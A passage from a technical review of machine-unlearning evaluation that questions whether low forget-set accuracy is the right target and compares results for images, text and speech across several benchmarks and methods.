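The second reason is that retrained models often perform well on the deleted data, which Cheng and Amiri regard as a privacy problem. But this performance comes from generalising. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a network retrained without a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 misclassified only 5.85 per cent of the deleted images. A network retrained without a forget set selected to be as hard as possible to unlearn misclassified none of the deleted images. Any error that an unlearning method adds on that second set is damage, because performing worse than the retrained model gains nothing.

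The choice between these standards can reverse a ranking. Suppose the retrained model classifies 94 per cent of the forget set correctly, about the figure for the random CIFAR-10 images, and two invented methods score as follows:

| Method | Accuracy on the forget set | Rank if lower is better | Gap to the retrained model | Rank if closer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2 | 2 points | 1 |
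| B | 60% | 1 | 34 points | 2 |

Method B may have forgotten no more than method A. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes people from models that estimate a viewer's engagement from video clips, also points out that an update can easily damage predictions for the forgotten people without bringing the model closer to one trained without them.

Going too low can also reveal the deleted examples, which researchers call the Streisand effect. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) found it in convolutional networks after improper forgetting. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) raises the concern that developers without a retrained model to guide them may train for longer to make sure that unlearning works. In its experiments, longer training made most methods forget too much, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

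Cheng and Amiri's remaining reasons are practical. Retraining takes a lot of computation, concepts are hard to tie to particular examples, and the original data may be confidential or lost. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) relies on retrained models but acknowledges how much computation they take, and calls reliable evaluation without them an open problem. *Position* (2026) recommends using the best available substitute and stating clearly what it is. It also distinguishes unlearning from controlling a model's output. Low performance is the right target when the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, whatever a retrained model would do. But unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain data, so it should not suppress an ability that the retrained model would have.

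For a random forget set, the test score can often serve as the target without retraining a model. The deleted examples come from the same source as the test examples, so a retrained model should score about the same on both. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cadet and colleagues, it scored 55 per cent on each. Cheng and Amiri come close to this idea later in their paper, where they warn against excessively low scores on the forget set and mention the gap between the forget set and the test set as a promising measure, but they leave the question of the right target to future work.

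By this standard, random labelling and SalUn probably made the model forget too much on IMDB. They brought accuracy on deleted reviews close to 50 per cent while the model remained good at classifying other reviews, but a retrained model would probably do about as well on the deleted reviews as on the test set. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB's similar accuracy on the forget and test sets is a better sign than Cheng and Amiri's measure suggests, although its retain-set accuracy should have stayed higher if the original model had memorised its training data. The evidence that random labelling and SalUn are the best general methods therefore depends heavily on counting low forget-set accuracy as success.

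The substitute is less reliable when the retain set contains examples closely related to the deleted ones, as in UCF101. It may also fail for time series, because a deleted year can be easier or harder to predict than the test period. An experiment on US share prices, described later, therefore measures directly how well a retrained forecaster predicts the deleted year.

The two standards agree more closely in class unlearning. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a network retrained without any handwritten 3s recognised none of them, so zero was the right target by either standard. But when the experimenters refitted only that network's last layer using all ten digits, it recognised 95.3 per cent of the 3s, against 97.5 per cent for the original network. The features it had learned from the other nine digits were almost enough to recognise 3s as well as the original did. A network that quickly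 relearns a deleted class may therefore have kept no information about it, so evaluators also need to compare how quickly a retrained network learns the class.

### What changes along with the modality

Even with a better measure, MU-Bench could not isolate the effect of modality, because many other things change from one dataset to the next. Some of the differences between four of the classification datasets are easy to put into numbers:

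| | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | Speech Commands | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | Images | Text | Speech | Video |
| Training examples | 50,000 | 25,000 | 85,000 | 9,300 |
| Classes | 100 | 2 | 35 | 101 |
| Training examples per class | 500 | 12,500 | About 2,400 | About 90 |
| Chance accuracy | 1% | 50% | About 3% | About 1% |

The number of classes affects both the methods and the scores. Random labelling has 99 wrong labels to choose from on CIFAR-100 but only one on IMDB. A fall to chance accuracy is also a much smaller change on IMDB than on CIFAR-100.

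The networks differ as well. Of these datasets, only CIFAR-100 has purely convolutional networks among its models, while HuBERT and Whisper combine a few convolutional layers with a transformer. Pretraining differs even more. BERT was pretrained on a large collection of text and HuBERT on unlabelled recordings, and an unlearning method has to work on models already shaped by that data. The facts deleted in BioFact come from pretraining, where they may appear in many documents. Deleting 18 biographies from a list of 183 is therefore a different task from deleting 5,000 photographs that were in only one training set.

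The degree of memorization may matter most, but it is unknown for all nine datasets because there are no retrained models. If a speech model recognises new recordings almost as well as those it trained on, there is little to forget, and a method that changes almost nothing may be close to ideal. The same method would fail on a CIFAR-100 network with a memorization gap of 43 points. A fair comparison would need similar gaps in each modality, or at least a measurement of each gap.

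The share of weights that a method may change also matters. Cheng and Amiri tried LoRA, a common way to adapt large models by training small added matrices instead of the full network. With random labelling, accuracy on the forget set was about 0.3 to 0.4 when the number of trainable weights was half that of the full network, but 0.7 to 0.8 when it was 20 per cent. Developers often adapt large speech and language models with a far smaller share than 20 per cent, so a method could fail to transfer simply because of how the developer trains the model.

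Later benchmarks have not solved the problem. None of the 14 benchmarks surveyed in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, July 2026) changes the modality while holding the network, pretraining, dataset size, number of classes and memorization constant. MU-Bench is the only one that covers images, text, audio and video. Of the others, eight test vision-language models, four test diffusion models and one tests speech. Sarwar and colleagues report that results are highly sensitive to the network, the dataset and the task, and they list unified benchmarks as an open problem. Their survey does not cover time series.

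Some newer benchmarks control for part of this by testing one model with two kinds of input. *UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unlearning removes the same knowledge from a model's answers to text alone and to text with images. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) independently varies the input used for unlearning and the input used for testing. With four methods and several models, forgetting carried over better from text with images to text alone than the reverse. Because the model and the knowledge stay the same, differences in network or pretraining cannot explain this asymmetry. But the experiment tests whether forgetting spreads within one model, and it does not include audio or video.

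Tuning remains a problem even in these more controlled tests. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), both UMU-Bench and the similar MLLMU-Bench use one set of hyperparameters for every method and model. Settings that work well for one may work poorly for another, so a low score may again reflect the settings rather than the modality.

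## Spoken keywords and speaker identification: failure and success on similar data

After *MU-Bench*, Cheng and Amiri tested the same five methods on speech alone. *Speech Unlearning* (Interspeech 2025) reports their results and concludes that speech is significantly harder to unlearn than images or text. Other researchers now cite this as an established finding, for example in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026). But in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), Pathak and Das report removing keywords and speakers almost completely from similar models, using a method they also ran on photographs.

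### Why speech might be harder

Cheng and Amiri give several reasons. Speech unfolds over time, so removing part of a signal could disrupt the whole sequence, and the meaning of a word can depend on stress and intonation. Speech is also continuous, without the clear boundaries that separate text tokens. A recording carries both words and a voice, and a network may represent the two together, so removing one could damage the other. Finally, neighbouring sounds shape each other (coarticulation), so the "k" in "key" differs from the "k" in "cool".

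Most of these reasons concern removing part or one feature of a recording. The experiments delete whole recordings or whole classes, so they don't require separating a sound from the audio around it. Some of the reasons also apply to other modalities, since text has long-range dependencies and photographs have no built-in boundaries between objects.

The mixing of voice and words is more specific to speech. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) gives this as the reason unlearning is hard in speech recognition, where a model should lose traces of a speaker but still transcribe what that speaker says. Keyword spotting and speaker identification do not test this directly, because keyword spotting scores only the word and speaker identification scores only the voice.

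Cheng and Amiri add that models generalise across pronunciations, so deleting some recordings of a word does not remove everything the model has learned about it. But a model retrained without those recordings would generalise in the same way.

### Results for keywords

For keyword spotting, Cheng and Amiri used Speech Commands, with 85,000 short recordings in 12 classes. They averaged the results over seven pretrained speech networks: two sizes of Whisper, two of Wav2Vec 2.0 and three of HuBERT. The sizes of the forget set and the time limit were the same as in *MU-Bench*. The original models scored 96.1 per cent on the test set, 97.4 on the forget set and 99.8 on the retain set. After unlearning, the accuracies in per cent were:

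| Method | Samples: test | Samples: forget | Samples: retain | Class: test | Class: forget | Class: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 12.3 | 52.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 23.5 |
| Random labelling | 90.4 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 57.3 | 24.2 | 63.1 |
| Bad teaching | 8.6 | 10.7 | 72.7 | 41.7 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| SCRUB | 8.5 | 11.2 | 72.2 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| SalUn | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 40.1 |

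In sample unlearning, gradient ascent, bad teaching and SCRUB made the models forget the deleted recordings but also reduced test accuracy to about chance, which is 8.3 per cent for 12 classes. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to the lack of a mechanism to protect the retain set, but by their own description only gradient ascent lacks one. Bad teaching and SCRUB kept over 70 per cent accuracy on the retained recordings, so their mechanisms seem to have had some effect. The models apparently could still classify the examples they continued to train on but failed on almost everything else.

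Random labelling and SalUn did the reverse, and Cheng and Amiri count their 95 per cent accuracy on deleted recordings as a failure to forget. But the forget set is random, so the test score can again serve as the target. Removing at most a tenth of the 85,000 recordings is unlikely to lower that score much, so the right target is probably about 96 per cent. Random labelling missed it by about one point, and even the original models would miss it by only 1.3 points. With so little to forget, the experiment can hardly show whether a method forgets well on speech.

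Random labelling had some effects that the yardstick does not explain, though. It lowered test accuracy by 5.7 points. It also widened the models' advantage on deleted recordings over test recordings from 1.3 points to 4.7, so some memory of the deleted recordings may remain. A membership inference attack classified 39 per cent of the deleted recordings as unseen, up from 17 per cent for the original models. Cheng and Amiri conclude from such scores that deleted recordings are still detectable, but only a retrained model would show what the score should be.

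The class unlearning results are worse, and here the metric does not explain the poor results, because zero accuracy is the right target when a whole class is removed. Random labelling still left 24.2 per cent accuracy on the removed keyword and cut test accuracy to 57.3 per cent.

Yet a developer can reach zero accuracy on that keyword without any training by blocking the model's output for it. Accuracy on the other keywords cannot fall, because blocking changes the model's answer to them only where it had wrongly chosen the blocked keyword. This is not real unlearning, since it only hides what the model has learned. But it shows that the poor accuracies come from the methods or their settings rather than from speech itself.

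### Results for speakers

For speaker identification, Cheng and Amiri used VoxCeleb1, with 148,000 recordings of 1,211 people. The original models scored 68.6 per cent on the test set, 85.6 on the forget set and 87.3 on the retain set.

| Method | Samples: test | Samples: forget | Samples: retain | Class: test | Class: forget | Class: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
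| Random labelling | 59.5 | 33.4 | 42.7 | 52.3 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| Bad teaching | 52.7 | 49.5 | 55.6 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 48.0 |
| SCRUB | 47.3 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| SalUn | 58.7 | 33.6 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 45.7 |

The speaker identification models had more to forget, as their accuracy was 17 points higher on the forget set than on the test set. A retrained model would probably score between 68.6 and 85.6 per cent on the deleted recordings. VoxCeleb1 contains several clips from each interview, so random deletion leaves similar clips in the retain set. Random labelling cut accuracy to 33.4 per cent, far below that range, so it changed these models too much. It changed the keyword models too little by Cheng and Amiri's measure, although they used the same networks and were also trained on audio.

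After random labelling, the models identified speakers better in test recordings (59.5 per cent) than in the retained recordings they were still training on (42.7 per cent). SalUn shows the same pattern. These results are puzzling because ordinary training should have the opposite effect.

### The curriculum-based remedy

Cheng and Amiri suggest curriculum learning, which takes account of how difficult each example is. They again use SuperLoss, which gives example $i$, with loss $l_i$, a weight $\sigma_i$ that minimises

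$$(l_i - \tau)\,\sigma_i + \lambda (\log \sigma_i)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a running average of the loss. An example with an above-average loss gets a weight below 1, and an easier one gets a weight above 1. The second term keeps the weights from moving too far from 1.

With SuperLoss, performance on the forget set fell from 44.7 to 17.3. Cheng and Amiri do not name the method or task, but 44.7 is close to 44.9, the average of the five methods in sample unlearning of keywords. If the figure is that average, and the three methods already near chance stayed there, then random labelling and SalUn must have fallen from 95 per cent to about 26. A retrained model would probably score about 96, so SuperLoss would have moved both methods further from the retrained model's score. As in *MU-Bench*, they give no test accuracy with SuperLoss.

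### Is there a direct comparison with images or text?

*Speech Unlearning* does not compare speech with other modalities. Cheng and Amiri ran no experiments on images or text, did not retrain models from scratch without the forget set, and did not compare their scores with results from other modalities. The published abstract nevertheless attributes the comparison to the experiments on the two speech tasks. The closest evidence is in *MU-Bench*, where average accuracy on the forget set was lower on Speech Commands than on photographs or video. By Cheng and Amiri's own measure, that makes speech the easiest of the three to unlearn. The claim that speech is inherently harder is therefore a hypothesis that the *Speech Unlearning* experiments did not test.

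### What a retrained speech model scores

*Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) uses retrained models to judge unlearning in voice assistants. A smaller experiment in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this comparison matters. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues fine-tuned Wav2Vec 2.0 to recognise seven emotions in 3,024 Italian recordings, then removed up to 100 recordings by one speaker. The scores below are for 100 removed recordings. Each score is the share of recordings the model recognised correctly for each emotion, averaged over the seven emotions, so chance is one in seven, or 0.143.

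| Model | Deleted recordings | Retained recordings | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.902 |
| Retrained | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.891 |
| UNSIR | 0.920 | 0.941 | 0.861 |
| Bad teaching | 0.154 | 0.993 | 0.902 |
| SCRUB | 0.143 | 0.981 | 0.878 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.132 | 0.995 | 0.906 |
| Random labelling with retain set | 0.106 | 0.984 | 0.884 |

The retrained model still recognised the emotion in 96 per cent of the deleted recordings. It did better on them than on the test set, perhaps because the training data still included the same speaker's other recordings, while all the test speakers were new. Ren and colleagues treat above-chance scores on deleted recordings as a sign of incomplete forgetting. UNSIR, which trains on artificial noise in place of the deleted data, did worst by that standard. But its score was closest to the retrained model's, and the other methods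 scored more than 80 points below the retrained model.

The experiment also contradicts the pattern in *Speech Unlearning*. NegGrad+ reduced accuracy on the deleted recordings to chance without lowering the test score. The network was Wav2Vec 2.0, a type Cheng and Amiri also used, and the forget set was about 3 per cent of the training data, within their range. Standard methods can therefore make a speech model fail on chosen recordings while it keeps working on others, although this is the wrong target for sample unlearning.

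### Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning

Pathak and Das designed their method, GPPU, for class unlearning. It uses features, the list of numbers that a network computes for an input just before its final classification layer. The method finds the direction in feature space that represents the unwanted class, then trains the network to stop using it:

1. Compute the features $h_i$ of every training example.
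2. Connect each example to the eight others whose features point in the most similar directions.
3. Replace each example's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' features. This should reduce the influence of unusual examples.
4. Average the smoothed features over the class to be forgotten and scale the result to length 1. This gives the forget direction $g$.
5. Fine-tune the last few layers for up to three passes over the data, so that features of the forgotten class have no component along $g$.

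The fine-tuning objective has the same two parts as most unlearning methods:

$$\lambda_p \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[(h(x) \cdot g)^2\big] + \lambda_r \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

The first term is zero when the features of forgotten examples are at right angles to $g$. The second is the ordinary task loss on the retain set. A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and subtract the unwanted component whenever the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot g)\,g$, but the weights then still contain information about the class.

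Once the network has produced its features, the procedure does not depend on the modality. For speech, Pathak and Das average the features over the length of the recording, so the result no longer explicitly represents the order of the sounds. This makes the method easy to transfer among classifiers, but it would need changes for a model that outputs a sentence or a forecast, because such a model has no class to average over.

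Pathak and Das assume that examples of other classes have almost no component along $g$, but this need not be true. In a ResNet, the features at this point are never negative, so the directions of two classes usually overlap, and the retaining term has to repair the damage to the other classes.

GPPU was tested on six image datasets and three speech datasets. Each speech experiment removed one class: the command "yes", one speaker, or the sound "s". The table gives Wav2Vec2-Large's accuracy on the removed class, then on the remaining classes. Results for the four methods on HuBERT-Large were within three points of these.

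| Method | Speech Commands ("yes") | VoxCeleb1 (one speaker) | LibriSpeech ("s") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.9 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 93.5 | 91.2 / 94.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.4 / 82.5 | 24.9 / 79.3 | 21.5 / 81.6 |
| Fisher forgetting | 12.5 / 88.2 | 15.2 / 86.1 | 13.9 / 87.3 |
| Quantum-inspired audio unlearning | 6.8 / 93.5 | 8.4 / 91.6 | 7.4 / 92.9 |
| GPPU | 0.2 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 93.1 | 0.2 / 94.6 |

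GPPU took about 30 seconds, roughly 20 times faster than gradient ascent and 6 times faster than the quantum-inspired method. On images, its accuracy on the removed class was between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, so it worked equally well on images and audio.

The older methods did not do worse on speech either. Fisher forgetting left 11 to 15 per cent accuracy on the removed speech classes, against 19 to 35 per cent on the image classes, and it also preserved the remaining classes better on speech. The networks differed between the modalities, so this does not prove that speech is easier, but we would expect the opposite result if speech were inherently harder. Pathak and Das describe the older methods as unstable on audio, leaving over 25 per cent accuracy on the removed class, but none of the figures in their table is that high.

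Class unlearning should bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero, but blocking that class as an output would do the same. Pathak and Das therefore also trained a new linear classifier on the altered features to see whether the class was still recognisable. On CIFAR-10, this classifier recognised 10 per cent of the forgotten aeroplanes, down from 95 per cent before unlearning. Pathak and Das take this fall to chance as proof of removal, but chance may be too low a target. In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, a network trained without any 3s still produced features from which 95 per cent of 3s could be recognised. GPPU may therefore suppress aeroplanes more strongly than retraining would. Pathak and Das ran this test only on photographs, so what remains in the speech models is unknown.

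Without the graph smoothing, accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class was 46.8 per cent instead of 0.2, almost as high as without the forgetting term (48.7). This is also surprising, because the forget direction is already an average over thousands of images. If most neighbours belong to the same class, averaging each image with eight of them first should hardly change it. The advantage over simpler projection methods would be more convincing if someone reproduced this result.

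### The quantum-inspired method

The second-best method in that table comes from Pathak, Shreshtha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Inspired Audio Unlearning*. It runs on ordinary computers, and the quantum physics is only an analogy. The method first reverses the sign of the final-layer weights for the unwanted class and shrinks them by about 30 per cent. It then gives the deleted recordings a label that spreads probability equally over all classes, and trains the model to be uncertain about them while staying accurate on the rest. Finally, it mixes a small part of the unwanted class's weights into those of the other classes, and the reverse. (The published loss has the wrong sign for this purpose, since minimising it would make the model more certain, but the gradient formula that follows has the right one.)

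Pathak and colleagues argue that methods for images cannot cope with the sequential nature of audio. However, no step of their own method involves time, and they say it works with any classifier. They also turned the recordings into spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and used these to fine-tune a ResNet18 and a small vision transformer pretrained on photographs. They could have isolated the effect of modality by fine-tuning the same networks on photographs as well, but they tested only audio.

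On Speech Commands with ResNet18, the method reduced accuracy on the removed class from 100 per cent to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes at 99.95 per cent. Removing more than one class was harder. On AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 people, accuracy on the remaining speakers fell from 96 per cent to about 66 after Pathak and colleagues removed two speakers at once, and to about 65 after they removed six in sequence. The success with one class is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a service that receives many deletion requests.

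Fisher forgetting left accuracy on the removed Speech Commands class at 100 per cent in this experiment, but about 12 per cent in Pathak and Das's. Both experiments used the same modality and recordings, so the difference must come from the network, the choice of class or the implementation.

### QR-Erase on text and speech

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, also tested one method in two modalities, this time text and speech. Their method works on the weights instead of the features. They fine-tune the model on the forget set and, separately, on the retain set, and record how each layer's weights change. A standard matrix procedure, pivoted QR decomposition, then finds the main directions of each change. With $Q_f$ and $Q_r$ for the two sets of directions, the method keeps only the part of the forget directions that does not overlap with the retain directions,

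$$\tilde{Q}_f = (I - Q_r Q_r^{\top})\,Q_f$$

and subtracts the corresponding change from the model's weights. A "layer-localized" version alters only the layers where fine-tuning on the forget set caused an above-average change.

For text, Lizzo and Heck removed arithmetic from the language model Llama 3 70B. The localized version cut the arithmetic score from 0.995 to 0.203, while the score on a related mathematics test fell only from 0.505 to 0.481. They also used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, to compare the unlearned model statistically with one that never learned the facts to be forgotten. After QR-Erase, the two models did not differ significantly, and the unlearned model kept 98 per cent of its general performance.

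For speech, they removed 10 per cent of the recordings or speakers in VoxCeleb2, a larger relative of VoxCeleb1. A model was correct if the right speaker was among its five best guesses. The results for the localized version, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Test: before / after | Forget: before / after | Retain: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, samples | 84.1 / 72.5 | 84.4 / 16.7 | 83.7 / 69.6 |
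| HuBERT, speakers | 73.5 / 70.0 | 73.1 / 11.3 | 73.4 / 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, samples | 94.1 / 85.9 | 94.4 / 15.7 | 93.7 / 86.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, speakers | 87.5 / 84.0 | 87.1 / 16.4 | 87.4 / 83.3 |

Lizzo and Heck present this as success in both modalities, but they used different standards. On TOFU the goal was to match a model that had never seen the deleted data, while on speech it was low accuracy on the deleted recordings. The original HuBERT scored about 84 per cent on deleted, retained and test recordings, so a model retrained without the deleted recordings would probably score about 84 per cent on them too. QR-Erase scored 67 points below that, and the original model, with no unlearning, would be much closer. In speaker removal the target is close to zero, so 11.3 per cent is a fairly good result.

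Bad teaching and SCRUB again greatly reduced test accuracy in sample unlearning. On HuBERT they left it at 53.7 and 48.2 per cent, close to the 52.7 and 47.3 per cent that Cheng and Amiri found for speaker identification. This supports their finding that standard methods, in their usual configurations, work badly on this task. But QR-Erase kept far more accuracy on the same recordings, so losses this large are avoidable with speech data.

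### Why the results disagree

The difference between class and sample unlearning cannot explain everything, because Cheng and Amiri found class unlearning hard as well. Three of the studies removed a class from Speech Commands with a method called gradient ascent, and even these results differ widely:

| Study | Network | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Amiri | Average of seven speech networks | 6.2% | 23.5% |
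| Pathak and colleagues | ResNet18 on spectrograms | 0% | 76.6% |
| Pathak and colleagues | Small vision transformer on spectrograms | 0% | 44.3% |
| Pathak and Das | Wav2Vec2-Large | 19.4% | 82.5% |
| Pathak and Das | HuBERT-Large | 17.9% | 84.5% |

This is probably partly because the name covers different procedures. Cheng and Amiri train only on the forget set. Pathak and colleagues also fine-tune on the remaining data, which makes their version closer to NegGrad+. Pathak and Das cite the same source for gradient ascent, so they may have fine-tuned on the remaining data too. They also removed a word, whereas Pathak and colleagues describe their removed class as a speaker.

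Averaging over networks may hide successes. If random labelling had left four of the seven networks at 95 per cent test accuracy and reduced the other three to 7 per cent, the average would be 57.3 per cent, the figure that Cheng and Amiri report for removing a keyword. There is no evidence that this happened, but moderate damage to all seven networks could produce the same average. The reported averages also combine forget sets of different sizes.

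Tuning probably favours the new methods. Pathak and Das searched for the best number of neighbours in their graph. In their ablation, accuracy on the removed class was 0.2 per cent with 8 neighbours, 3.5 per cent with 5 and 5.8 per cent with 20. Cheng and Amiri had no method of their own to promote, but they describe tuning only for the original models. No speech study here describes a search for the older methods' best settings comparable to Cadet and colleagues' search on images.

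The remaining difference is in what was deleted. GPPU was tested only on whole classes, where a retrained model would also have accuracy near zero. The main failure in *Speech Unlearning*, 95 per cent accuracy on deleted keywords, comes from sample unlearning, where a retrained model may score about as high. If so, the two results are compatible, and only the loss of test accuracy and the poor results for whole classes still need explaining.

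## Removing a speaker from a voice assistant

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually wants every recording of their voice removed, whatever they said in it. Koudounas and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, UnSLU-BENCH, around this kind of request. Its models classify spoken commands, such as "turn up the heat in the kitchen", using a fixed list of intents. The speaker's identity is not one of the labels, so this is sample unlearning, and a model retrained without the speaker should still classify most of that person's commands correctly.

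| Dataset | Language | Intents | Pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | English | 31 | Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT |
| SLURP | English | 60 | Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT |
| ITALIC | Italian | 60 | XLS-R 128, XLS-R 53 |
| SpeechMASSIVE | German and French | 60 | XLS-R 128, XLS-R 53 |

XLS-R 128 was pretrained on 128 languages, and XLS-R 53 on 53. The XLS-R 53 models had also been trained to transcribe the language in question before being trained to recognise intents.

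Five of the eight methods are familiar: fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and UNSIR. A sixth, CF-k, fine-tunes only the last layers, here just the final one. The other two are versions of bad teaching. In the standard version, the incompetent teacher is the pretrained network before training on the task. In the light version, it is a random prediction generator. Each method ran for one epoch, with a choice of three learning rates.

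Koudounas and colleagues picked the people to forget at random from those with at least 100 recordings. The forget sets made up 2.5 to 5 per cent of the data. For each combination of dataset and network, they retrained a model without these people's recordings, which the earlier speech study by Cheng and Amiri did not do.

### Keeping speakers apart

One person's recordings share a voice, an accent and often a microphone and a room, so they are not statistically independent. A model can learn these shared features along with the words.

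Suppose Anna recorded 200 commands, and a random split puts 150 in the forget set, 25 in the retain set and 25 in the test set. The retrained model still learns Anna's voice from the 25 retained recordings, so it does not show how a model that has never encountered her would behave. The membership inference attack also becomes less reliable. It compares the forget set with the test set, so it could miss that the unlearned model still recognises Anna's voice if this helps the model on both sets.

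Koudounas and colleagues therefore put each person in only one of the three sets. They made new splits of SLURP, called SLURP*, because the official splits have speakers in common. Shared speakers are also a problem outside unlearning. *Representation based meta-learning for few-shot spoken intent recognition* (2021) tests models with and without this overlap because it may inflate the results.

Separating the speakers could also let an attack tell the forgotten people from the test speakers without detecting any memory, if the forgotten people are harder to understand. This effect seems to be small, because the attack scored between 0.478 and 0.532 on the ten retrained models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

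The retrained models can also be used to check whether test accuracy can stand in for retraining when the forget set consists of whole speakers. In nine of the ten pairings listed in *UnSLU BENCH* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025), the project's code repository, the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten speakers was within four points of its accuracy on the test speakers. The exception was XLS-R 128 on Italian, which scored 63 per cent on the forgotten speakers and 71 on the test speakers. The forget sets probably contain only a few people, so one person with an unusual accent or a poor microphone could account for this difference.

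### Two English datasets

The main measure is macro F1. For each intent, F1 combines how many of the model's guesses of that intent are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all intents, and 1 is perfect. The results for Wav2Vec 2.0 were:

| Model | Fluent Speech Commands: test | Fluent Speech Commands: forget | SLURP*: test | SLURP*: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
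| Original | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.689 | 1.000 |
| Retrained | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.707 | 0.711 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.638 | 0.970 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.695 | 0.986 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.701 | 0.995 |
| CF-k | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 1.000 |
| UNSIR | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
| Bad teaching | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.999 |
| Bad teaching, light | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.680 | 0.995 |
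| SCRUB | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.999 |

On Fluent Speech Commands the memorization gap is 0.003, so there is almost nothing to remove and leaving the model unchanged would be nearly ideal. On SLURP* the gap is 0.289, and no method closed more than about a tenth of it. HuBERT's scores changed more on SLURP*. NegGrad+ lowered its forget-set score to 0.852, against a target of 0.715, but also lowered its test score from 0.712 to 0.630.

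How the datasets were made helps explain the difference. Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) asked every Fluent Speech Commands participant to read the same 248 phrases twice (*Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*). After one of the 77 training speakers is deleted, dozens of others still say the same phrases. Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* that the test set contains no new phrases.

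SLURP's commands cover 18 domains and are more varied than those in earlier datasets, according to *SLURP* (2020). Deleting a speaker may therefore also delete wordings that few other people used. ITALIC is an extreme case because it has only one recording of each sentence, so deleting a speaker removes all of that speaker's sentences from the training data.

This suggests that Fluent Speech Commands would be harder with a different forget set. Arora and colleagues made new splits of the data and tested four older models on them. The models were 92 to 94 per cent accurate on commands from new speakers, but only 78 to 88 per cent accurate on new wordings. If a developer deleted every recording of certain phrases, the retrained model would probably do noticeably worse on them, and the memorization gap would be much larger than 0.003.

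Research on images points the same way. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a memorization score for each training example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

They found that most methods came closer to the retrained model when the forgotten photographs had low memorization scores. Unlearning was also harder when the network represented the forget and retain sets similarly, which they call entanglement. Random labelling and SalUn did especially badly when entanglement was high, perhaps because training the network to mislabel one photograph also changes its predictions for similar ones. Fluent Speech Commands probably combines high entanglement with low memorization, since a deleted recording of "turn on the lights" closely resembles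 many retained ones. An aggressive method could therefore do a lot of damage on this dataset for almost no benefit.

The two English datasets also differ in their number of intents and in training time, with 2,800 training steps for Fluent Speech Commands and 30,000 for SLURP*. An experiment on SLURP* alone is better evidence that memorization matters. Koudounas and colleagues trained Wav2Vec 2.0 for between 5 and 60 epochs, then applied NegGrad+ with the same learning rate each time. The attack scores show how much the model still reveals about the forgotten speakers:

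| Training epochs | Test F1, retrained | Attack, original | Attack, after NegGrad+ | Attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.561 | 0.496 | 0.510 |
| 7 | 0.419 | 0.566 | 0.524 | 0.515 |
| 11 | 0.487 | 0.593 | 0.480 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| 60 | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.611 | 0.506 |

When the model had trained for up to 11 epochs, NegGrad+ ended within 0.014 of the retrained model's attack score. After 60 epochs of training, the difference was 0.105, and NegGrad+ had closed only about a seventh of the original gap. Koudounas and colleagues suggest that long training makes the model's decision boundaries rigid. The model would then favour the right intent by a wider margin, so one epoch of small changes would be less likely to alter its answer. They recommend about 11 epochs as a compromise, but few developers would accept a test score of 0.49 when longer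 training gives 0.71.

The result went from near success to near failure even though the data, network, task and method stayed the same throughout this experiment. Differences in memorization could therefore explain much of the apparent difference between speech and images, including why speech seems inherently harder to unlearn.

### A combined score that rewards speed

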